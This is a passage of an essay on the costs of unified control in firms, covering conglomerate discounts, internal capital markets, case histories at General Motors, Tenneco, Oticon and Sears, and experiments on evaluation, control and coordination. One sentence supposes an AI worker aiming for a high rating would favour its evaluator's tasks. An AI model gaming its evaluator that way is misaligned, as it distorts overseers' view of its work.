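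In *Does diversification destroy value?*, Owen Lamont and Christopher Polk answered the objection about choice. A conglomerate can become more diverse without buying or selling any businesses if investment booms in one of its industries and slumps in another. Lamont and Polk found that firms lost value when this happened. Since the firms had not chosen the change, it is hard to attribute the loss to the kind of firm that diversifies.

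The average conglomerate discount is a poor measure of what unified control costs, because much or all of it may come from how conglomerates are compared with single-business firms. The evidence that a firm is worth less when its divisions' prospects differ more is a better guide. The discount also varies with what a conglomerate sells. Hoberg and Phillips, in *Conglomerate Industry Choice and Product Differentiation*, compared the business descriptions in companies' annual filings. Conglomerates were worth less than matched single-business firms when a set of such firms could easily replicate their products, and worth more when their products were distinctive. This is roughly what Coase would have expected, since there is little point in organising inside a firm what the market already does well.

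### Whether investment follows opportunity

Economists have also looked at the investment itself, usually measuring a firm's opportunities by *Q*, the ratio of its market value to the replacement cost of its assets. A high Q means investors think a dollar of new equipment in the business would be worth more than a dollar, so the business should expand. A division has no share price of its own, so researchers use the typical Q of independent firms in the same industry.

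Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010), in *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, compared independent firms with conglomerate divisions that were unrelated to the rest of their parent's business. The divisions' investment responded less to Tobin's Q. Most of the difference came from industries with good prospects, where divisions invested less than independent firms did. The result held in a matched sample of divisions and independent firms of similar size, age and profitability in the same industry and year.

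*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) examined 165 conglomerates in 1979. Their divisions invested less than stand-alone firms in high-Q manufacturing industries and more in low-Q ones, and the pattern was strongest in small divisions. By 1994, 53 of the conglomerates were still independent and diversified, 55 had sold their unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and 57 had been bought or liquidated. Investment in the firms that concentrated on one business became more like that of stand-alone firms.

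In both studies, the distortion was greater where top managers owned few shares. That matches Scharfstein and Stein's model, since a chief executive with a small stake bears little of the loss when she moves money to a weak division.

The main weakness of these studies is that a division may not have the same opportunities as the independent firms in its industry. A conglomerate's small electronics division might make simple parts for the conglomerate's other divisions while independent electronics firms design new products. The division would be right to invest less, but researchers would mistake this for neglect. Judith Chevalier checked for this in 2004 by looking at pairs of firms before they merged. Their investment already showed patterns that researchers had taken as evidence of subsidies between divisions, though no shared headquarters could yet have moved money between them.

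Other studies found that internal capital markets work well. Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips found in 2002 that the vast majority of conglomerates grew across industries as a profit-maximising firm would, as *Firm vertical boundaries, internal capital markets, and firm performance* recounts. Gregor Matvos and Seru found in 2014 that firms with several divisions coped better when outside lenders and investors pulled back. A healthy division could fund a promising one that no bank would lend to, an example of headquarters intervening where it helps.

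### One conglomerate's internal records

Published accounts show how much a division spent but not how much its manager asked for. Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, obtained both figures for a multinational conglomerate with 5 divisions and 22 business units over five years. They also surveyed the unit heads and measured how powerful and well connected each was.

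Every manager over-budgeted, asking for more money than the unit went on to spend. But when the conglomerate received a cash windfall, powerful managers got larger shares of it and raised their investment about 40 per cent more than less powerful ones. The powerful managers' units then performed worse.

The worse performance helps to rule out one innocent explanation, that headquarters gave more money to managers it knew well because it understood their projects better. In that case, their extra investment should have paid off at least as well as anyone else's. Differences in the managers' ability didn't explain the pattern either, as far as Glaser and colleagues could measure ability. Still, headquarters might have sincerely overrated the managers it saw most often, which would be a mistake of judgement rather than a favour.

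The study also shows that lobbying matters most when a firm receives a windfall. Departures from a planned budget need an explanation, but nobody has planned for a windfall, so headquarters has more discretion and managers have more reason to press their case. Milgrom's advice to limit discretion where a decision matters more to the managers than to the firm would apply here, for example through a standing rule that windfalls go to shareholders. But such a rule would also stop headquarters from funding a good project that turned up in the same year.

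Twenty-two units in one company can't show how common this is. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs for *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms*. Most of the executives' companies divided money among divisions by net present value, which is a project's expected earnings in today's money minus its cost. They also relied on the division manager's reputation, the timing of the project's cash flows and senior managers' "gut feel". Executives in Europe and Asia reported that corporate politics and a wish to spread money evenly also affected the decision.

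In the survey, chief executives were more likely to delegate decisions when the firm was large or complex, and less likely when they knew a lot about the project themselves. Team theory predicts this pattern, because the centre should leave a decision to the unit when the centre's own information is poor. The survey suggests that many headquarters at least try to intervene selectively. But the executives were describing their own behaviour, and few people would tell a researcher that they fund weak divisions to avoid arguments. The role of reputation is also ambiguous, because headquarters may rely on it to guard against managers who exaggerate or because a good record shows who can forecast accurately.

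### Where frequent intervention went with better results

Most of this evidence concerns how headquarters divides money, but Nell, Pedersen, Glock and Foss studied what happens when headquarters overrules subunit managers. WU Vienna's *How can headquarters intervention promote strategy implementation?* describes an early version of the work and defines intervention as overruling a subunit's decisions. The published study, *Functional Strategy Implementation in Multi-Unit Organizations* (2025), looks at decisions that headquarters had formally delegated to those managers, so each intervention went back on that delegation.

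The researchers twice surveyed 528 subunits of a large European financial services company. The subunits were in 13 countries and belonged to 48 functions, such as IT and human resources. The researchers asked several people how often headquarters intervened and combined the answers into a measure of the general climate in each function.

Subunits carried out their function's strategy better where people saw headquarters as intervening often. In Notes from a Strategy Scholar, Foss suggests that managers come to see frequent intervention as normal and learn from it what headquarters cares about. A rare intervention may do more damage because nobody can predict it or be sure what it means. On this view, headquarters should perhaps be less selective about when it intervenes.

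This is a counterexample to the common belief that overruling managers always demoralises them, but one company can't show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. All the subunits had the same top management and were in a heavily regulated business, where people may expect orders from above. The measure of climate also varies only between 48 functions, so the comparison rests on far fewer than 528 cases.

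Even within this company, the cause is uncertain. Headquarters may intervene most in the functions it considers important, and those functions may also get better managers and more money. Measuring twice helps, but it doesn't remove existing differences between functions. Randomly assigning functions to more or less intervention would remove them, though few companies would agree to that.

The study measures how well subunits carry out strategy, which is different from how much value they create. If headquarters picks a bad strategy, a subunit that ignores it may leave the company better off. Williamson worried that managers who expect interference stop maintaining machines and looking for cheaper processes, which they could do while following every instruction. The study also compares more intervention with less inside one firm, so it doesn't show how the subunits would have done as separate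 companies.

### Separating interests from information

Most of these findings would look the same whether managers were selfish or merely ill-informed. One example is the evidence that conglomerates spread investment too evenly. Suppose the ideal investment is 130 in a strong division and 70 in a weak one, and headquarters relies on reports that capture 60 per cent of the variation in the divisions' prospects. A headquarters that wants only the best for the firm should discount an unusually good report somewhat, because part of it will be error. On average, it will invest 118 in the strong division and 82 in the weak one. An economist who compared these figures with independent firms' investment of 130 and 70 would find a subsidy of 12 from the strong division to the weak one, even though nobody had lobbied for it.

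One difficulty with this explanation is that headquarters can look up an industry's Q as easily as an economist can, so a lack of reports shouldn't make it underrate a whole industry. But it may still not know which projects to fund there. A manager who has spent twenty years in electronics knows which plant to expand when demand rises, while a headquarters that follows ten industries might add 5 per cent to everyone's budget.

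The evidence on diversity among divisions fits the same two explanations. Divisions with very different prospects may quarrel more, as in the model by Rajan and colleagues, but they are also harder for one headquarters to understand and compare. The acquired inventors in Seru's study may have slanted their reports to protect their budgets. Or a headquarters that knew nothing about their field may have funded only the projects it could follow, in which case even loyal inventors would have produced the same unoriginal patents. The finding that related mergers did less harm also fits both explanations, because a headquarters that understands the work is both better informed and harder to fool.

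To separate the effects of interests and information, a study needs something that changes people's interests without changing what they know, or the reverse. Top managers' shareholdings come fairly close. Owning more shares doesn't make a chief executive better at reading reports, so the link Ozbas and Scharfstein found between small shareholdings and distorted investment suggests that interests are the cause. But managers tend to own a smaller fraction of larger companies, which are also more complicated, so information problems could still explain some of the link.

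The study by Glaser and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of harm from managers' conflicting interests, because the windfall went to well-connected managers whose units then did worse. If all the managers had shared the same goals, a powerful one would have passed the windfall to the unit that could use it best. He might still have overrated his own projects, but he would have had no reason to use his connections to win the argument.

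Evidence for information costs is rarer. Antoinette Schoar found in 2002 that when a firm bought plants in a new industry, the new plants became more productive, but its existing plants became less so, and productivity fell overall. She called this the "new toy" effect because managers seemed to turn their attention to the new plants. The effect fits Geanakoplos and Milgrom's model of limited attention, and loyal managers with the same number of hours would also have to choose how to divide their time. But they might divide it better if other managers favored new plants partly because they were more fun to run.

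Xavier Giroud used airline timetables to study what happens when headquarters can learn about its plants more easily. When a new route shortened the trip from headquarters, investment at the plant rose by 8 to 9 per cent and productivity by 1.3 to 1.4 per cent. The route changed nobody's goals, so the longer trip had clearly been hurting these firms. An executive who visits more often both learns more about the plant and catches more shirking, and Giroud's figures include both effects. A plant whose managers shared headquarters' goals would gain only from the better information.

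## Case histories of divisions in conflict

Case histories sometimes show who knew what and what people had promised, which statistics on hundreds of firms rarely do. At General Motors, Tenneco and the Danish company Oticon, head office interfered with people who expected to run their own affairs. Sears, by contrast, told its units to behave like separate businesses.

### General Motors and the copper-cooled engine

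In 1920, General Motors was a group of carmakers that had mostly started as independent companies and still thought of themselves that way. It was also desperately short of money, which Hinckley's *Turning copper into gold* (2021) blames on William Durant's second spell in charge. Durant's successor, Pierre du Pont, wanted a cheap car to compete with Ford's Model T. He thought he had found one in the company's research laboratory, which Charles Kettering ran.

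Most car engines used water for cooling. Kettering's engine used air instead, with copper fins around its cylinders, which made it lighter and mechanically simpler. Copper is hard to join to iron, but by January 1921 the laboratory had a furnace for doing so and expected the cylinders to cost about $2 each.

Du Pont wanted a four-cylinder version for the Chevrolet division and a six-cylinder version for the Oakland division. He planned to stop making Oakland's water-cooled cars in December 1921 and show the new model in New York a month later. Head office had chosen the product, and the divisions had to build and sell a car they had not designed.

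Oakland tested the car in the autumn of 1921, and it failed every test. The head of the division told du Pont that he would need at least six months to get the engine ready for production, and that his own engineers already had water-cooled models ready for 1923. *The 1923 Copper-Cooled Chevrolet*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, reports that the engine also failed Oldsmobile's separate tests while Kettering's staff were still declaring it ready. Alfred Sloan, who would soon replace du Pont as president, was unenthusiastic about the engine because it was hard to manufacture, according to The Auto Channel, but Chevrolet went ahead with it.

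The cars overheated and ran badly. Chevrolet recalled and destroyed nearly all of the 759 it had built, according to *1923 Chevrolet Coupe*, The Henry Ford museum's description of one of the few survivors. Kettering threatened to resign and develop the car on his own, but du Pont and Sloan talked him out of it. Losing the cars probably hurt the company less than the uncertainty did, because for about two years the divisions could not be sure which engine to plan for.

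Both sides had private reasons for their positions, but they also had different evidence. Oakland's engineers had a rival design, and Kettering had his reputation at stake. The engine had done fairly well in the laboratory, apart from uneven cooling, and Kettering believed that road tests would solve the remaining problems faster. Hinckley mentions warnings from Kettering himself, so the laboratory may have been less confident than its critics thought. The engine's failure on the road suggests that Oakland and Oldsmobile were right about it, whatever their motives. The failure doesn't prove that air cooling was hopeless, since a reluctant factory can build a good design badly, and the Franklin company sold air-cooled cars for decades.

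In his memoir, *My Years with General Motors*, Sloan drew a lesson about organisation, faulting head office for backing the laboratory against the people who would have to make and sell the car. The lesson suited Sloan, who had doubted the engine and went on to run the company. He was also writing some forty years later, and Jalopnik's *A Brief History of Gasoline* remarks that he chose his words carefully.

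In *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* (2001), the sociologist Robert Freeland argued that General Motors deliberately gave division managers a say in policy for much of its history, because managers who have helped to make a plan are more willing to carry it out. Textbooks often credit Sloan instead with a clean separation, in which headquarters sets policy and the divisions carry it out. The usual objection to giving division managers a say is that they will use it to lobby for their own divisions. The engine dispute shows the risk of leaving them out, since Oakland's managers had information that du Pont needed before he set his dates.

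### Tenneco and Houston Oil and Minerals

Tenneco had almost 100,000 employees and sales of more than $15 billion when it bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200 employees, sales of $383 million and a reputation for aggressive exploration. Tenneco knew that it was mainly buying people. It promised to leave Houston independent and offered the explorers pay, bonuses and benefits that nobody else at Tenneco received.

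Houston's staff complained that Tenneco took far too long to define the package, and Tenneco then dropped it to keep pay uniform. Many of those who left joined small oil producers that offered stock options, production bonuses and a share of the revenue from any oil they found. The staff-loss figures, including the 25 per cent of explorers, come from *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, and Williamson took them from a 1982 article by Getschow.

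Those figures have no comparison group. The oil industry was booming, and small producers were making offers that large companies in general could not or would not match. If small producers would have hired away 15 per cent of Houston's explorers even without a merger, the merger accounts for only 10 of the 25 percentage points.

Still, of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a broken promise. Tenneco can hardly claim ignorance, because it had offered the right terms at the start. It may have misjudged how quickly people would leave, but it gave up the special terms for Houston's explorers because the terms caused trouble with other employees, who thought them unfair. The explorers could enforce the promise only by leaving.

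Some large firms avoided the problem by buying only part of a company. In 1984, General Motors bought just 11 per cent of Teknowledge, an early artificial-intelligence company, explaining that if it bought the whole company "we would kill the goose that laid the golden egg". Business Week counted 140 arrangements of this kind between large and small firms in 1983, up from 30 in 1980. A large firm with a small stake has no right to overrule the small firm, so it doesn't have to promise to leave it alone, but it also can't step in when that would help.

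### Oticon's spaghetti organisation

Oticon makes hearing aids. Its share of the world market fell from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent in 1987, as customers turned to aids that fit inside the ear. Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988 and at first approved almost every expense himself, however trivial. He cut costs sharply but didn't think this would be enough for long.

On 8 August 1991, Kolind moved the headquarters to a new building and abolished its departments, calling the result the "spaghetti organisation". Employees had no fixed desks and wheeled their papers around on trolleys. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, interprets the reorganisation as an attempt to imitate a market inside a firm. Employees could propose projects, advertise them on an electronic notice board and join as many as they liked. Project leaders competed for staff and negotiated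 their pay.

Head office still had to approve every project, through a committee of Kolind and three other managers. The formal test was easy to pass, since a project only had to fit Oticon's business and show a positive return over three years at a 30 per cent discount rate. But the committee also reviewed projects every three months and could stop one or move its people at any time.

The early results were excellent. Oticon halved its development time, partly by reviving work on in-the-ear aids that the old organisation had started in 1979 and then neglected. By 1993, half of its sales came from products introduced in the previous three years. Profit rose from 1.8 per cent of sales in 1991 to 17.9 per cent in 1994.

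Meanwhile, the committee intervened very often. It didn't publish general plans because it expected them to go out of date, so teams couldn't predict what it would do next. At a 1995 meeting called "Take shots at top management!", employees complained that the committee interrupted projects for no apparent reason and that Oticon was much better at starting projects than finishing them. The company began to retreat the following year. It put a layer of business teams above the projects, closed the electronic notice board and started appointing project leaders from above. It also adopted a policy of sticking with projects once it had approved them.

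The harm from the interventions is hard to quantify. Sales kept growing throughout, and by 1999 they were almost four times their 1991 level. The visible damage was to morale and to the projects the committee interrupted, and no one seems to have measured how much work was lost.

Foss thinks that broken expectations were the main cause of the retreat. He considers several other explanations:

- Employees signed up for more projects than they had time for, and project leaders lured people away from each other. Oticon had about 70 projects running at once but kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest.
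- Some teams kept knowledge to themselves because they were competing for the company's resources.
- Project leaders lobbied the committee for high priority, which made it easier to attract staff.

Foss judged the overbooking serious but argued that Oticon could have fixed it without reorganising, for example by limiting each person to two projects. But the same argument applies to the interventions, since Oticon could have kept the notice board and stopped interrupting projects. Oticon dealt with both problems in the same reorganisation, so nobody can tell which one made it necessary.

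Kolind didn't exactly break a promise, either. As Foss points out, the committee never promised to leave projects alone and apparently saw no reason to. Employees inferred the promise from what Kolind said about freedom and self-organisation. The committee believed it knew more than the teams did about a project's commercial and technical prospects, and sometimes it was probably right, since new technology had made some projects pointless. Employees' expectations may also explain why frequent intervention did harm at Oticon but accompanied better results in the financial company that Notes from a Strategy Scholar describes. If people expect headquarters to intervene, intervention doesn't go against anything they were counting on.

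Foss relied mostly on earlier accounts of Oticon, along with interviews with Kolind and a personnel manager in 2000, and he set out to develop one interpretation instead of testing several equally. *Untangling spaghetti* (2014), a teaching case from the Swiss business school IMD, gives a different history. According to the case, the bottom-up organisation increased sales for almost two decades but became too fragmented and costly as the company grew. The failure of an expensive new product and the arrival of a new president then led to a redesign. In that version, the problem was coordination, and the important changes came long after 1996.

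### Sears under Edward Lampert

Edward Lampert's hedge fund bought the retailer Sears in 2005 and merged it with Kmart. At first he ran the combined company centrally to control costs. In January 2008, Sears Holdings announced that it would divide the company into units to "empower individual businesses". Some units sold goods, while others managed the company's brands, property or online business. Each unit got its own leader, an advisory group of senior executives and its own profit and loss statement, according to Progressive Grocer's *Sears Reorganizes Ops In Five Biz Units*.

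Sears had good reason to want separate accounts. In the 1960s, it averaged so many costs across the company that managers could hardly tell where it was making or losing money (Colvin and Wahba, 2019, *Sears' seven decades of self-destruction*). Leaders who can see their own unit's profit can find waste that doesn't show up in a company-wide average.

But the units of a department store affect each other's profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Sears profit drops 47% in quarter* reported that in early 2008 Lampert was considering selling some of Sears's own brands, which included Craftsman tools and Kenmore appliances, through other retailers. Suppose this would earn the brand unit an extra 8 a year but cost Sears's own stores 12 in lost business. The company would be 4 worse off, but the brand unit's accounts would show a gain of 8. If the brand unit instead gained 12 and the stores lost 8, the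 company would gain 4, but the leaders of the store units would have good reason to block the sale.

The same thing happens with shared space. Suppose a display by the front door would earn the tool unit 25 or the appliance unit 20, but appliances would also attract shoppers who spend enough on clothes to earn the clothing unit 15. The company would earn the most, 35 in total, by giving the space to appliances, but if the units bid for it, the tool unit will win.

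Separate firms also have this problem, but they can use property and contracts to deal with it. The owner of a shopping mall, for example, often charges a department store a low rent because it brings in customers for the smaller shops. The units of Sears had incentives similar to those in a market, but they couldn't own their floor space, sue each other or take their brands elsewhere, so their leaders had to appeal to headquarters.

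Sears has become a standard cautionary tale about units fighting each other for shared resources. That reputation rests largely on what former executives told journalists, and it is hard to say how much the fighting hurt the company. Colvin and Wahba report that Sears's sales did not grow in any year after Lampert took over, that it had made no profit since 2010, and that it closed more than 3,500 stores before and after filing for bankruptcy in 2018.

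Very little of this is clearly the fault of the new structure. Profit had already fallen by 47 per cent in the quarter that ended just after Lampert announced it. According to Fortune (2011), he was more interested in buying back shares than in rebuilding the company's brands. Colvin and Wahba trace the decline to the 1950s and 1960s, when a series of complacent chief executives underestimated discount stores, and to a disastrous move into financial services in 1981. They don't discuss the 2008 structure, although they mention "warring executives" at Sears in the 1970s and 1980s, before Lampert arrived.

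To the extent that the units did fight, they fought because their interests conflicted, and the separate accounts Lampert set up had created that conflict. It didn't require greed, because a leader who was told to improve his unit's profit could do so and still make the company poorer. Lampert had promised the units separate accounts, and their trouble came from his keeping that promise.

### What chosen cases can prove

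Writers on organisation remember these four cases because something went wrong. A headquarters that intervenes twice in ten years, and is right both times, rarely gets a book or a business-school case. Finding out how often selective intervention fails, or how much it costs on average, would therefore require studies of many firms. The four cases also don't show that the failure was fatal, since General Motors overtook Ford within a few years of scrapping its engine, and Oticon prospered before and after its reorganisation.

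A single case can show that something is possible. Tenneco's experience refutes the claim that a firm can always preserve an acquired company's incentives by promising to, because Tenneco broke such a promise despite having every reason to keep it. Cases can also reveal the order of events, which a firm's accounts would not show. For example, Oakland reported the engine's failure before Chevrolet began production, which matters because it means that du Pont had the warning and did not act on it.

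Case histories are much weaker evidence about causes, because several things usually changed at once and the people explaining the events have often taken sides. Someone who believes in divisional independence can read the engine dispute as proof that headquarters should leave divisions alone, while someone who believes in central research can conclude that the divisions sabotaged a new idea. To choose between these readings, a historian would have to know how the engine would have done in a division that wanted it to succeed.

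### The same disputes with a shared goal

If everyone in these companies had been goal-aligned, Tenneco's problem would have almost disappeared. Houston's explorers would have stayed without special bonuses as long as they were worth more to Tenneco than their pay, and their colleagues wouldn't have minded if the explorers had been paid more than they were. Tenneco would not have needed to make the promise.

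With well-meaning leaders, the conflict at Sears would also largely disappear. The leader of the brand unit would turn down a sale that earned his unit 8 and cost the stores 12, and the tool unit would give up the space by the door. But the leaders would need to know those figures, and a profit and loss statement doesn't record how many people came in to look at a refrigerator and left with a shirt. They could still put the wrong display by the door, and they would still have had to compete with Walmart.

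A shared goal inside Sears also would not have changed other companies' interests. Dean Witter, a brokerage firm that Sears had bought, launched the Discover credit card. The card did even better after Sears spun Dean Witter off, because other retailers could then accept it without helping a competitor.

Even if Oticon's project teams had stopped hoarding knowledge and lobbying the committee, they could still have overbooked themselves. Suppose an engineer joins three projects that each need four months of her time. If she does them one after another, they finish after 4, 8 and 12 months. If she divides every week among them because all three leaders sincerely think theirs is urgent, they all finish after about 12 months. This delays the first project by eight months and the second by four, and the third finishes no sooner. Someone has to decide which project comes first, but Oticon had 70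 projects running and records of fewer than 20, so nobody there knew enough to decide well.

Employees who shared the company's goal would also have resented the committee's interruptions less. But the committee could have been wrong just as often, and when it was, its interruptions would still have wasted work.

The engine dispute would have been calmer, because Oakland's engineers wouldn't have been biased towards their own design and Kettering wouldn't have threatened to leave. But they could still have disagreed about whether the engine worked. Suppose everyone starts by giving the engine an even chance of being sound. A sound engine passes the laboratory's test nine times out of ten and an unsound one six times out of ten, so a pass raises the laboratory's estimate to 60 per cent. On Oakland's road test, a sound engine fails three times out of ten, because early prototypes have faults,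 and an unsound one fails eight times out of ten. If the engine fails that test, Oakland, which has seen only its own result, lowers its estimate to 27 per cent.

If the two sides exchange results and agree about how reliable the tests are, they both arrive at 36 per cent and should keep the engine out of production. But the laboratory might honestly believe that mechanics who had never seen an air-cooled engine would set it up badly, so that even a sound one would fail Oakland's test seven times out of ten. The failure would then be only weak evidence against the engine, and the laboratory's estimate would be 57 per cent. The two sides would disagree about whether to build the car even though they had the same results and wanted the same thing.

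A longer trial, with a few dozen cars and mechanics both sides trusted, would probably have settled the argument. Goal-aligned managers would have agreed to one more readily, since nobody's career would have depended on the result. It would still have taken time and money, and General Motors was short of both. Without such a trial, du Pont had to decide whose judgement to trust. He chose Kettering, who had invented the electric self-starter and had been right about many things before.

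## Experiments with human participants

Du Pont decided about the engine only once, so we can't check what General Motors would have done if nobody's career had depended on it. An experimenter can give the same task to similar groups of people and change one thing, such as who judges their work or how many of them must act together. That makes it easier to tell whether private interests or missing information caused a loss.

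### Pleasing the supervisor who decides

A Chinese government programme sends more than 30,000 graduates a year to rural townships, where they work as clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Most of them badly want a permanent post afterwards. Each graduate has two bosses of equal rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader. Both give her tasks, but only one writes the evaluation that her promotion depends on.

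de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, used this arrangement to test for influence activities. Working with two provincial governments, they took all 3,785 graduates in the programme there and chose one of each graduate's two bosses at random as her evaluator. They told two-thirds of the graduates at the start of the year who the evaluator was. The other third found out only at the end, so they had to assume that either boss might judge them. The researchers didn't tell the bosses.

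VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022) describes an experiment in which graduates had two bosses, one of whom was chosen by lot to evaluate them. Because the choice was random, the two bosses should have given similar ratings on average. But when graduates knew which boss would evaluate them, that boss rated them 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other did. When they didn't know, the gap was only 0.02.

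Hiding the evaluator's name also improved the work. Colleagues, who answered anonymously and didn't compete with the graduates for promotion, gave them an average score of 5.34 when the evaluator's identity was secret and 5.12 when it was known. The difference is modest, about as large as the one between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges, according to an earlier version of the study, *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2020). Pay moved in the same direction, which helps because colleagues' opinions might be unreliable. The graduates who didn't know their evaluator earned 2.4 per cent more, and some of their posts pay extra for things like night shifts.

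To see why, suppose an hour spent on one boss's pet project, or on making him tea, raises his opinion of a graduate by 1 and doesn't change the other boss's. An hour of ordinary work raises both bosses' opinions by 0.7. If she knows which boss will evaluate her, she gains more by pleasing him. If each boss is equally likely to evaluate her, an hour spent pleasing one of them is worth only 0.5 to her on average, so she gains more from ordinary work.

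Much of the effort to influence evaluators that the researchers could measure went into real work. Graduates worked harder on tasks that came from their evaluator and thought those tasks more important. The evidence for personal favours, such as collecting a boss's children from school, was only suggestive. So part of the loss came from graduates neglecting some useful work to do other useful work that their evaluator would notice.

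About a quarter of the graduates left the study, mostly because they or their bosses changed jobs, but the rate was similar whether or not they knew who would evaluate them. The study is unusually good evidence that influence activities exist and do some harm, because it followed people in real jobs for most of a year. It is less clear that a firm could copy the remedy. Hiding the evaluator's name requires at least two possible evaluators, and the earlier version found that it worked better when the two bosses wanted similar things. Under unified control, everyone knows who has the final say, although headquarters could still choose evaluators by lot.

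A goal-aligned graduate would divide her time according to what the township needed. She would learn nothing about those needs from who evaluated her, because the researchers chose the evaluator at random. But an AI worker whose role goal was to get a high rating would have the same reason as these graduates to favour its evaluator's tasks.

### Setting a minimum

A boss who interferes can also lose the goodwill of workers who were already doing more than he asked. Falk and Kosfeld (2004), in *Distrust*, tested this with a game in which a worker decides how much to do for a boss at the worker's own expense. The boss moves first and can set a minimum. A boss who expects the worker to be selfish should set one, since it is free and guarantees him at least that much.

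Most bosses chose not to set a minimum amount of work, and workers did less on average when a boss did set one. Falk and Kosfeld attribute this to workers seeing the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Whether a boss gains by setting a minimum depends on how many workers are generous and how much they resent the minimum. Suppose half would freely give 30 and the other half nothing, for an average of 15. With a minimum of 10, the selfish half give 10. If the generous half cut back to 12, the average falls to 11, and the boss would have done better without the minimum. If they cut back only to 27, the average rises to 18.5.

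Later results are closer to the second case. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) reports three repetitions of the experiment, with 364 participants and low and medium minimums. The results largely conflicted with the original findings. The hidden costs were mostly small, and trust between bosses and workers was low. Other experimenters reproduced the original loss but found that it disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. Resentment of control is probably real, but it depends too much on the people and the setting to explain why firms stop growing.

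The original experiment is also mildly encouraging for selective intervention. Most of the bosses did not use their power to interfere, and Williamson thought managers at headquarters would find that kind of restraint very hard. But the bosses faced only a single decision, and they had no bad quarter after which they might have been tempted to interfere.

Workers who shared the firm's goals wouldn't resent a minimum, and one below what they already gave wouldn't require more of them. But it could mislead them. If a boss sets a minimum of 10, they may conclude that 10 is all the firm needs. A minimum set too high would make them waste effort, even if they complied willingly.

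### Groups that depend on their weakest member

Neither experiment varied the number of people who have to work together. The best-known ones that do began with van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player secretly chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice sets the result for everyone, as when colleagues write chapters of a report that can't go out until the last one is ready. In dollars, each player earns

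0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. All the players therefore want the same outcome, and nobody gains by slacking when the others choose 7. But each player pays for their own effort, and someone who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

The players couldn't talk. After each round, they saw the lowest choice and then played again. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects the fifth-round results of several such experiments.

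| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters because one doubtful player is enough to spoil the result. Suppose you think each of the other players has a 90 per cent chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. Choosing 7 is better than the safe choice of 1 only if the chance that *all* of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner that chance is 90 per cent. With 14 others it is 23 per cent, so 1 is the better choice for you and for anyone else who thinks as you do. On these figures, effort is worth the risk only in groups of seven or fewer.

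If you are goal-aligned and count everyone's earnings equally, raising the lowest effort from 1 to 7 is worth $1.20 to each member, while your extra effort still costs $0.60. In a group of 15, choosing 7 is worthwhile as long as the chance that everyone else does is above one in thirty. With the same 90 per cent trust in each person, effort is now worth the risk in groups of up to 43. Shared goals therefore raise the limit on group size considerably but don't remove it. They should also raise trust, since each member knows that the others have less reason to play safe.

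One version of the experiment supports the idea that players choose low effort mainly because each bears the cost of their own effort. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes groups that had already played the ordinary game and then played again with no cost for effort. In the first round, 84 per cent of players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent of the players dropped to 1 within five rounds.

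Because the outcome depends on the lowest choice, a few low choices matter even when almost everyone chooses 7. If each of 15 people independently chooses 7 with a probability of 96 per cent, all of them do so only about 54 per cent of the time. With 100 people, it would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. People can still make mistakes or misunderstand the game when effort is free and they have no reason to play safe.

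A manager in a real firm could tell everyone to choose 7. That would help, though perhaps less than one would expect, since Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate. However, a few experimenters got better results from groups of seven or eight by changing the rewards.

### Growing slowly

Some large groups do succeed, including firms that depend on teamwork, and Weber suspected that this is because they start small. In his experiment, five groups that began with 12 students all fell to the worst outcome. He started other groups with two students, who nearly always reached the best outcome, and then added people, usually one at a time, until each group had 12.

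In nine of the grown groups, newcomers could see the lowest choice from every earlier round. Three of the nine held the best outcome for at least two rounds at the full size of 12, four fell to the worst outcome by the time they reached that size or soon afterwards, and two settled in between. In three further groups, newcomers knew nothing of what had happened before, and all three collapsed by the time they had eight members.

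The samples are small, and if each group counts as one observation, a difference as large as that between the nine groups and those that started at full size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Still, no earlier group of that size had kept everyone at 7 even once.

The lowest choice dropped 34 times, and 24 of those drops came just as somebody joined. One group seems to have decided that the lowest choice should fall by 1 whenever the group grew, and several members started lowering their effort in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let a manager choose how fast the group grew. All four managers went too quickly at first, but two started again more slowly and reached 12 people with a lowest choice of 6 or 7.

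People may do better still if they can choose their own group. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) used a version of the game that rewarded larger groups, and let players leave groups and merge them. Large groups with the best outcome came to prevail in most of the experimental communities. Small groups set a standard of full effort, and doubters eventually adopted it. An authority that assigned everyone to one organisation would lose this way of sorting people, because nobody could leave.

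Newcomers who shared the group's goals would still need to know what the group had been doing. In the groups where newcomers lacked that information, at least six of the ten chose less than 7 on their first turn, which could have been an honest guess about what the others would do. A firm that copies its workers could give every new copy a record of what the group had done, so it would have less reason to grow slowly.

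### Merging two private languages

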